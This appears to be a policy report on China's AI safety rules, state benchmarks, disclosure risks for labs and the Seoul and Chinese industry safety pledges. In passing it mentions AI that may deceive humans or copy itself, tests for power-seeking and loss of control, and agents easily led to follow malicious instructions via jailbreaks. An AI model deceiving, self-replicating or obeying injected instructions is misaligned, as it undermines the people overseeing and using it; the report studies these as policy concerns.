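The two filing standards are harder to classify than the rest. The catalogue lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as "recommended", but according to the standard's introduction, it supports filing work. A company that wants its chatbot cleared therefore has good reason to treat the pass marks as compulsory. However, the Georgetown researchers who translated the standard doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese firms compete so hard and replace models so quickly.

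Courts could also give official advice some force. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court has taken a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim must show both harm and fault by the provider. According to the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A judge deciding whether a developer had been careless might consider the framework's recommendations, though that is a guess about future cases.

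### Can a lab comply without testing for dangerous capabilities?

SemiAnalysis argues that a Chinese lab can comply with every rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests how much a model could help someone cause harm, such as by breaking into a power grid or growing a pathogen. The filing standards mostly support this claim.

The best evidence against the claim is a sentence in TC260-003, the document that labs used for their filings. Its wording on frontier risk is mandatory. Providers "shall" pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that may deceive humans or copy itself, and focus on the danger that people use AI to "write malware or create biological or chemical weapons".

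But the sentence is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. A lab has to prove that it checked its training data for obscenity and that users can turn off data collection within four clicks, but it doesn't have to report anything about malware or pathogens. The main text of GB/T 45654 does not repeat the sentence, and its model tests cover content, refusals, monitoring, updates and the separation of training systems from live ones.

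The 31 risks do include the promotion of terrorism and danger to other people's health, so a careful lab might add questions about poisons or explosives to its bank. Those questions would show only whether the model refuses, and not how much it could help someone who has removed its safeguards, which matters a great deal once the weights are public.

Chinese legal scholars also write as if no such duty existed. AI Safety in China describes a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences for a national AI law that would require developers to monitor and assess catastrophic risks. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University write that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models, and they want a permanent centre to do it. These proposals would be surprising if filing already involved such assessments.

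SemiAnalysis's claim therefore holds for the filing standards, and none of the other binding rules described here clearly contradicts it. But an ethics committee or a regulator could ask a particular lab for a dangerous-capability test without any published rule requiring it. A lab may also run such tests because its own staff are worried or because foreign customers ask for them.

The rules may also change. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who used its first meeting to call for anticipating frontier risks. But the priorities TC260 published days later were risk grading, companies' security maturity, companions, agents, guardrails and data protection, with no separate item for dangerous-capability tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control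 and the risks of combining AI with biology. A test requirement may well follow, but so far the regulator has only flagged these risks.

### Testing by state-linked institutes

State-linked institutes also test models and publish some of what they find. In mid-2025 Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks that had attracted attention when they appeared. Only the one from CAICT, the state-affiliated testing academy, was still producing regular results. SuperCLUE had last added models to its safety benchmark in January 2024, although it was updating its other benchmarks every week or so. Flames, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023.

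Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh. Developers can run some of these tests themselves, and SuperCLUE had produced a separate security benchmark with a police research institute. But an outsider who reads an announcement of a new Chinese benchmark should check a year later whether anyone still uses it.

CAICT's record is better, with quarterly results, but the scope of its tests has changed a lot. The first edition, in April 2024, included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". At the end of that year, CAICT reported how well 16 models resisted attacks, and its first report of 2025 covered only hallucination (made-up output).

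In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, which added frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The newsletter AI Safety in China calls it the most thorough overhaul yet. The first results under the new version dealt with agents that run on phones and other devices, and CAICT's test plans for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. According to the newsletter, it was unclear when CAICT would evaluate the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

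CAICT, a state-linked institute, publishes most of its scores without naming the models, so customers can't tell which ones did badly. CAICT knows, and the companies may too. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

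In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry, MIIT, invited companies and experts to help build a second state benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 specific risks in five categories.

Those numbers match GB/T 45654 exactly, and the research centre helped draft that standard. So the new benchmark will probably test mainly what companies already test for their filings. It could still be useful, since a common set of questions would be harder for each lab to tailor to its own model. But none of the six headings is frontier risk, so a good score may show only that a company's chatbot is polite and politically safe.

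### Informal contact before a release

Labs also deal with officials outside the formal process, and some of this contact is on record. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft GB/T 45654 alongside the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Staff at these companies therefore had an established way to discuss safety tests with state bodies, and presumably know which officials to contact.

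Evidence that officials approve individual releases informally is much weaker. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 article on how Beijing might react to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, states that developers keep in regular informal contact with regulators, but cites no example. One of its writers suggests that a lab with such a model would probably tell the regulator and seek informal approval, fearing a crackdown if it released the model too hastily. This is a reasonable conjecture about the future, but it isn't evidence of what labs do now.

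The article also contains three long scenarios, labelled as fiction, about an imaginary model called GLM 6. They include secret meetings at the CAC and a government programme called Project IceFeather. A reader who sees these details elsewhere without the label could easily mistake them for reporting.

ChinaTalk, by contrast, reports no sign of close official scrutiny when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3, both powerful open-weight models. It also reports that the government did not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. But informal approval would leave no public trace. If an official had phoned Moonshot to approve Kimi K3 a week before its launch, the launch would have looked the same.

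The article cites firmer reporting on what officials were considering, a Reuters story of 7 July 2026 that regulators were weighing limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. Such limits would require a way to identify those models. Lily Ottinger, one of the article's writers, also argues that the people with the expertise to brief the government on a model's dangers have a stake in the AI race, so even frequent contact may leave officials with an overly optimistic view.

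### How much credit to give a silent lab

American labs publish safety results partly to persuade customers, legislators and journalists, who can't see the labs' internal tests. Before a domestic launch, a Chinese lab most needs to convince the CAC, which gets its own report. Once the CAC is satisfied, the lab gains little at home from publishing the same results. It can therefore report extensively to the regulator and publish nothing, without trying to hide anything.

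The reporting is mostly about content, though, so a lab should get credit mostly for content testing. If a lab has filed a chatbot with the government but published no safety results, an observer can be fairly confident that it has tested the chatbot on subversion, discrimination, obscenity and privacy, since it could hardly have filed properly otherwise. The filing is very weak evidence that the lab has tested whether the model can help design a pathogen. At most it shows that the lab has people who know how to run a test and write it up.

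Each lab's record should list the filing in a separate column from published results, with the date and the name of the filed model or service. If the lab has since released a stronger model, the entry should also note any sign of a new filing. If there is none, the observer knows that the lab once satisfied the regulator about an older model, but the in-house reassessment rule is the only reason to think it ran the content tests again.

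## Weighing what it costs a lab to speak

A Chinese lab may lose something by publishing its test results, and how much it risks depends on what it discloses. It could announce a capability (the model can write working cyberattacks), admit a weakness (its safeguards fail under certain attacks), report an incident, or let foreigners in for talks and testing. Officials in Beijing and Washington worry a great deal about some of these and hardly at all about others.

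No source links any of the measures described here to a particular lab's silence. A cautious executive might fear such measures, but concluding that this fear led a lab not to publish requires an inference.

### Ant Group and Alibaba Cloud

The best-known Chinese case of speech followed by punishment comes from finance. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and controlling shareholder of the payments company Ant Group, told a conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" and that regulators were holding back innovation. Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest listing ever. Four financial regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to begin.

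The exchange said that regulatory changes might leave Ant unable to meet the conditions for listing, and this explanation had some basis. On the day of the summons, regulators published draft rules that would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of the loans they made jointly with banks. Ant kept only about 2 percent of its loans on its own books. But officials had known about Ant's lending for years and stopped the listing ten days after the speech, so many observers concluded that the speech had provoked them, which is a reasonable guess.

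AI labs now seeking listings, such as Z.ai and MiniMax, likewise need the goodwill of regulators who can stop the process at a late stage, so their executives have good reason not to criticise AI policy in public. However, publishing how often a model resists jailbreaks differs from Ma's attack on the regulators because it criticises nobody. A listing also requires some disclosure, since a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its main risks to investors.

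Alibaba Cloud's case is much closer to safety testing. In November 2021 its security team found a hole in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to record what they do. The hole let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. On 24 November the team told the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j, as security researchers normally do. MIIT, the industry ministry, heard about the hole only on 9 December, from somebody else.

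On 22 December the Chinese press reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud replied that it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was and had failed to share the information in time. The suspension was mild for a company of that size, but it was public and came less than four months after a new reporting rule took effect.

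### Would the reporting rule cover a model's weaknesses?

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued that rule, on security vulnerabilities in "network products", in July 2021. Its main demands are:

- A company that learns of a hole in its own product must report it to MIIT within two days.
- If the hole is in another supplier's component, the company must tell that supplier at once.
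- Nobody may publish information about a hole before a fix exists, unless they have consulted the product's maker and the ministries have assessed the case.
- Nobody may exaggerate the danger or publish tools for exploiting the hole.
- Nobody may give unpublished details to a foreign organisation or person, except the product's maker.

As far as the rule's text goes, Alibaba Cloud's offence in the Log4j case was failing to tell the ministry within two days. People often describe the case as a punishment for telling foreigners first, but the rule required Alibaba Cloud to tell Apache, because Apache makes Log4j.

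The ministries wrote the rule for ordinary software and hardware, and there is no known case of anyone applying it to a language model. It clearly covers a security flaw in the servers behind a chatbot, and it might also cover a jailbreak. If it does, the ban on publishing before a fix exists would leave a lab able to publish almost nothing specific about how people get round its safeguards, because many jailbreaks have no complete fix, especially in open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. A failure rate, such as "12 percent of attacks succeeded", would be much safer to publish than a working attack, because attackers can't use it.

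Cyber tests raise the problem more directly. A model that is good enough at hacking will find new vulnerabilities in real software during evaluation, and the rule covers those discoveries. The lab can tell the software's makers, but until fixes are released, it can't share the details with a foreign testing institute or publish them as proof of what its model can do. It can avoid this restriction by testing the model on old vulnerabilities with known fixes, or by reporting only a score. The rule therefore delays one kind of evidence but doesn't affect most safety results.

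### New controls in 2026

In 2026 Chinese agencies tightened control over who may leave the country and who may buy AI companies, and they discussed who may use the best models. Some of these controls are published law, while others have been reported only by a few anonymous sources.

| Measure | Date | Legal basis | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus | April | NDRC order | Enacted | News agency report, no reliance on unnamed sources |
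| Tighter rules on overseas deals | June | Government rules | Enacted | Same report |
| Travel approval for leading AI staff | Reported 26 May | None published | Reportedly in force | Unnamed sources |
| Talks on limiting overseas access to top models | Reported in July | None yet | Discussed | Three unnamed sources |
| Leaks of AI technology as a national-security offence | Same talks | Would use the national security law | Discussed | One unnamed source |
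| Exit bans to protect technological security | 15 September | State Council regulation | Enacted | Published rules |
| CAC inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot | Reported 22 September | Data-security rules | Open, no penalty decided | Unnamed sources |
| Travel approval for some families | Reported 28 September | None published | Reportedly in force | Unnamed sources |

Beijing ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, reports the order. It adds, from unnamed sources, that the authorities investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. The order is good evidence that Beijing will stop AI technology from leaving even after the buyer has paid. Founders might now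 hesitate to take foreign money or set up a head office abroad. But the order concerned a sale, and nothing in it would stop a lab from publishing a test result.

#### Travel

Bloomberg first reported that agencies had begun to require approval for overseas trips by people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek whose AI work the agencies considered strategically important (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Other outlets ran the same text, including ThePrint (*China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026), which makes the story look better attested than it is. Ghosh (2026) wrote the same day, in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

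Four months later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of that story, notes that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether it covers the families of all the restricted staff. According to Internetua's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which also follows Bloomberg, two of the sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the family rule, and officials plan to add more names over time.

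If the reports are right, the travel approvals would mainly reduce contact with foreigners. A researcher who can't easily fly to a safety conference has fewer chances to compare methods with foreign colleagues or arrange an outside test, but can still post a technical report online. The approvals might also affect disclosure indirectly, because an executive whose children need permission for a holiday has a personal reason to stay on good terms with officials. None of these accounts mentions officials refusing a trip because of something a lab had published.

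The exit rules have a firmer basis, since the State Council released them in July. They let the authorities stop citizens who break the regulations on importing and exporting technology from leaving China. Newtalk reports a second condition, that the conduct may endanger China's industrial or technological security. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that people who engage in illegal activities abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return.

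Giving a foreign partner a detailed account of how a lab trained its model might count as exporting technology, though a table of refusal rates hardly would. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how far the rules reach only from actual cases. A lab's lawyers face the same uncertainty, and would probably advise caution about sharing anything technical privately with foreigners.

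#### Overseas access

The commerce ministry's meetings matter more for dangerous capabilities. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and NDRC officials attended, and The Straits Times' sources said the talks covered closed and open models, including some not yet released. The limits might apply only to future models, and the sources could not say whether or when they would begin. In November the US House committees still described the limits as something Beijing had "reportedly considered".

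Such limits could resemble a proposal that Chinese legal experts made at a roundtable in May, summarized in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. The proposal would divide open-source AI into three tiers. Basic tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would face a security review, and developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could offer them only within China. The proposal comes from scholars, and the commerce ministry has not said it will follow it.

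A lab's own published results would be the easiest evidence for sorting models into such tiers. A lab that reported a sharp rise in its model's ability to hack or to help with pathogens would be giving a reason to put that model in the top tier, where it would lose its foreign users. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China might come to find such models "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form" (Shen, 2026).

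Only one source has described the idea of making leaks a national-security offence, and that person said it would cover the leak or theft of proprietary technology. A company that publishes its own results has not leaked them, but an engineer who told a foreign researcher or a journalist about a worrying test would run a much greater risk than before. Outsiders sometimes learn about unsafe practices only from employees like this.

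#### The inquiry into user data

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a 154-page report accusing seven Chinese labs of distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said the labs had relayed their customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers. Twelve days later The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator, the CAC, was investigating two of them. The regulator was concerned that Chinese users' data might have ended up with an American company.

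According to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), the CAC summoned all seven labs but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot. Sheer volume does not explain why it chose those two.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, as Anthropic counted them | Period | A focus of the CAC inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | No |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | May to July | Yes |
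| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | Not given | No |

Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, attributed the focus on these two companies to "the examples the report detailed". Anthropic had written that the forwarded prompts contained names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of users. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, adds in *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026) that CAC staff went to both companies' offices to question executives and employees, and that officials feared the exposure of military and police data. Sputnik was summarising Western press reports, so its article is not independent confirmation.

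If Yang is right, specific published examples prompted the official inquiry, while a campaign more than six times larger than Moonshot's attracted less attention. That would discourage any lab from publishing detailed accounts of incidents, especially those involving user data. But a foreign competitor published the examples in this case, so keeping quiet did not protect either company. The inquiry also has no obvious bearing on results about jailbreaks or biological weapons.

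### Costs in Washington

Labs have more reason to fear the Entity List than any other American measure. American companies need a licence to export to any organisation on it. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. Labs that hope to stay off the list have reason to avoid publicising skills with obvious military uses. Z.ai is already listed, so it has less to lose by publicising them.

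Other American controls apply to Chinese labs whatever they disclose about their tests. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The US government, as well as Anthropic, has accused Chinese labs of distillation. Sputnik reports that on 8 September American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and suggested that Beijing may have known. The next day, China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. After that, a lab would most obviously leave out details about where its training data came from. Disclosing tests of what a model refuses to do carries little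 such risk, though reporting a sudden jump in a capability score could prompt people to ask how the lab achieved it.

Two committees of the House of Representatives have gone furthest in turning these complaints into policy. The inquiry began with the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. It ended on 20 November with a report that makes 12 recommendations, none of which is law yet. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and to have the models systematically evaluated.

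Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, features prominently in the committees' argument. In the foreword to the House Committee on Homeland Security report, the chairmen cite an American developer's finding from September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier. They add that NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and that someone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. They also cite break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A lab that disclosed such an incident itself would give the committees more evidence of this kind.

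Admitting a weakness can hurt a lab in Washington too. After CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025, NIST warned that their shortcomings in security and censorship could put developers, consumers and American national security at risk. In a report with recommendations for the Commerce Department, the think tank CNAS (2026) writes that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. It cites that figure alongside evidence of the models' hacking ability, so Chinese models count as a threat both when they are powerful and when they are easy to manipulate.

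### One test result, two governments

Suppose a Chinese lab finds that its next open-weight model can break into well-defended networks, and publishes the result. Chinese officials would then have a reason to keep a valuable technology at home by confining the model to China or stopping its release altogether. American officials would have a reason to restrict the lab's suppliers and customers in order to keep a dangerous technology out. The lab would lose foreign business in either case.

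If a lab publishes nothing, foreigners have to guess at its safety practices. Committee chairmen in Washington already write that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing". Without an account of what the lab tested and who decided on the release, an American official has little evidence against that view. Banning sensitive uses is then an easy choice, because it requires no knowledge of the particular model.

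Publishing good results might not help a lab much either. The committees found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, so a lab that published clean results from such evaluations could be told that the tests had missed the problem. This reduces the benefit of publishing, at least with Congress. A European bank or an Indian software company might be easier to persuade.

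Silence also protects an open-weight lab only briefly. Once the weights are out, anyone can measure what the model can do, and the evidence that the chairmen used against Z.ai came from an American developer and a US agency. A lab that says nothing at launch may avoid scrutiny for a few weeks, but it then faces the same finding about what its model can do, along with the suspicion that it either knew and said nothing or never checked. Silence helps a lab more if its model is closed, because outsiders can test only what the company lets them use.

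American labs face some of the same risk. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and in June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. In its account, the Straits Times does not claim that the announcement caused the order. But Anthropic has kept publishing despite having good reason to fear controls, which suggests that such fear is not enough by itself to silence a lab.

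### Which statements carry the risk

The ratings below are estimates of how strongly each risk would discourage a lab from making each kind of statement. They are based on the published or reported content of the measures, and another reader could reasonably rate several one step higher or lower.

| Risk | Capability | Weakness | Incident | Contact with foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halted listing | Little | Little | Some | Little |
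| Vulnerability rule | Some, if tests find new holes | Some, strong for working attacks | Strong for security holes | Strong for unpublished holes |
| Travel approval and exit bans | Little | Little | Little | Strong |
| Orders like the one on Manus | Little | Little | Little | Strong for deals |
| Limits on overseas access | Strong | Little | Some | Some |
| Leaks as a security offence | Some | Some | Some | Strong |
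| CAC data inquiry | Little | Little | Strong | Strong if it involves user data |
| Entity List | Strong | Little | Some | Little |
| Distillation accusations | Some | Little | Some | Little |
| House committees' proposals | Strong | Some | Some | Little |

Within China, the only strong reason for a lab to hide a dangerous capability comes from limits that officials have discussed but not adopted. The measures already in force mostly cover people, deals, data and software vulnerabilities, and Chinese law does not currently punish a company for reporting what its model can do. A lab might still reasonably act on what it expects the government to do next, particularly if it attended the commerce ministry's meetings.

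The dates also count against blaming the measures of 2026, because most of the missing results were already missing before any of those measures existed. SemiAnalysis's count, which goes back to 2021, ends on the day the exit rules took effect, a week before the CAC inquiry became public. Bloomberg's first travel story appeared only eight days before the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index. The two older precedents came early enough that they could have had an influence, but neither involved a company that had published a safety test.

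None of the ten risks gives a lab much reason to hide which dangers it tests for, who can stop a release, or what it would do about a bad result. On 3 December 2026, ten weeks after news of the CAC inquiry broke, DeepSeek published a policy that covers roughly these points. Political risk is therefore a plausible excuse for withholding an exploit score, but a poor one for not publishing a list of tests. The list may be missing for a more ordinary reason, such as a small safety team.

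## Checking pledges against later conduct

Promising to run safety tests takes a lab even less effort than publishing a list of them. Chinese AI companies have made such promises jointly since 2024, at the invitation of foreign governments or of bodies close to the Chinese government. The promises are public and dated, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies published afterwards.

### The Seoul commitments

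The British and South Korean governments organised the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. Of the sixteen companies that signed, Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese one, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). More companies joined on 7 February 2025, days before the next summit, in Paris. MLex (2025) counted MiniMax among them, and the start-up 01.AI brought the Chinese total to three.

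The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. According to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company would define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, and set out what it would do if a model reached it. If it could not keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model.

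The signatories also promised internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats", and public transparency about how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they should share these with trusted bodies such as their home governments. Z.ai could therefore show some test results only to Chinese officials without breaking its pledge, but the framework has to be public.

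Nobody is responsible for checking whether labs keep their commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a lab some months behind the American leaders could argue that its models don't count. That argument might excuse the lab from testing a particular model, but hardly from publishing the framework it promised.

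### The alliance pledge of December 2024

The Chinese pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body guided by the industry ministry, MIIT. CAICT, the ministry's testing academy, drafted the text. Of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count, all but Moonshot and StepFun were among the 17 signatories. The English version, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu", which makes them easy to overlook. ByteDance signed through its subsidiary Volcano Engine.

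| Subject | Seoul commitments | Alliance pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", not defined |
| Stopping a model | No development or deployment if risks stay above the threshold | Nothing |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By dedicated experts, before each release or update |
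| Publication | A framework by February 2025, and how the company carries it out | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and potential risks |
| Outsiders | Explain what part they play in assessing risk | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| Private sharing with government | Yes, for details too sensitive to publish | Nothing |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and specialised teams |
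| Open models | No separate clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Protection of unreleased weights | Detailed clauses on both |

The alliance pledge is more detailed on data and infrastructure, and it covers open models, which matter more to Chinese labs. But it lacks the thresholds an outsider would need to tell whether a company has broken it. A company can choose any baseline and need not publish it.

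The testing clause doesn't require a company to publish its results either, so a lab could test every model it releases, publish no results, and still keep that promise. The transparency clause requires more disclosure, but it lets companies disclose risks through service agreements, so a warning in the terms of use that answers may be wrong could arguably be enough.

The pledge has no binding enforcement, but CAICT followed up on it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that CAICT asked the signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

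### Was DeepSeek absent in 2025?

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several other institutions launched an updated version of the commitments in the name of CnAISDA, the network that represents China in international safety discussions. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the first five commitments unchanged, including those on testing and transparency. The sixth now covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios", without defining either term, and no longer mentions agents or robots. The update also adds a seventh commitment, to international exchange.

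Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A commenter on the article disputes that there was a second round and says the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed. According to the comment, DeepSeek was among the companies that had just reported on how they were carrying out the first pledge.

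The documents mostly support the commenter on the first point. According to the framework's text, CnAISDA's members launched it, and CnAISDA's founding members are universities, research institutes and state-backed labs. CAICT's announcement doesn't name any company that signed the new version. Concordia AI found that the pledge's website listed the original 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, and five new ones: Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. DeepSeek had therefore not withdrawn. If Elmgren and colleagues meant that DeepSeek was absent from the launch, that is very little evidence about its safety work.

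In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT counts 22 signatories and says that 18 companies disclosed their practices in July 2025. The website presents 43 practices, on subjects such as team structure, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI judged them fairly generic and said they gave no detailed view of any one company. A customer could learn from them how Chinese companies say they red-team, but not whether Tencent had red-teamed the model the customer was about to install.

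As far as CAICT's report shows, nobody had verified the companies' disclosures. More than a year after the pledge, CAICT was still proposing trials in test environments and work with third parties to check them.

Employees would know if a lab had skipped a test it promised, but the Chinese labs have published few protections for employees who speak up. The Future of Life Institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10 in its July 2026 index. Anthropic scored 5.7, OpenAI 5.4, Alibaba 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai 0. The institute gives no points where it finds no information, so DeepSeek and Z.ai may have internal policies that it could not see.

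### Do the promises converge?

Singer argued in January 2025 that the Chinese and Seoul promises were so similar, sometimes word for word, that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. In his view, Beijing often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration in 2023. He also thought MIIT's backing gave the pledge weight, since the alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 had laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

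Singer concedes that the Chinese text lacks Seoul's red lines. He suggests that officials may have found them too restrictive when they wanted to signal support for AI after their crackdown on technology companies.

In the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville objects that "safety and security" means the same in the pledge as in the state's content standards, and so describes a party-led programme that puts political security first. He notes that Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet its model answered one question by denying that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process". He adds that such controls come close to a catastrophic risk that the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton describes, in which authoritarian governments use AI to shape public opinion.

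Both men read more into the testing clause than it contains. Singer writes that both pledges include red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese clause does not mention them. Nor does it mention political content. It gives priority to a model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and to its performance in fields such as education, medicine and finance, so read literally, it is mostly about whether a product works reliably.

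Colville's reading fits the companies' incentives better, because a lab must run content tests anyway to get a chatbot cleared and could count the same tests towards its pledge. In July 2025, the new wording on misuse gave Singer's reading some support. At the same event, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

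Singer also hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish frameworks. Two signed, but neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed by November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). By October 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest had written that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

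### Who kept the Seoul promises

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute looked for a published framework at each company and graded what it found, which allows a comparison with Western signatories.

| Company | Signed Seoul | Signed the alliance pledge | Framework published by June 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | C+ |
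| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | No | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | D |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Yes | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | F |

The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so the latest check on them is the one by Elmgren and colleagues in October 2025.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai had published a framework and was putting it into practice. Eight months later the institute wrote that Z.ai had no published framework and urged it to produce one. The later statement is more credible because it agrees with Elmgren and colleagues, and because the November entry does not name any document. For the November entry, the institute may have relied on what Z.ai told it, as it did for Anthropic and xAI.

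xAI's case shows how misleading such self-reports can be. In November the institute listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers. The July index found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision, although the Seoul signatories had promised one.

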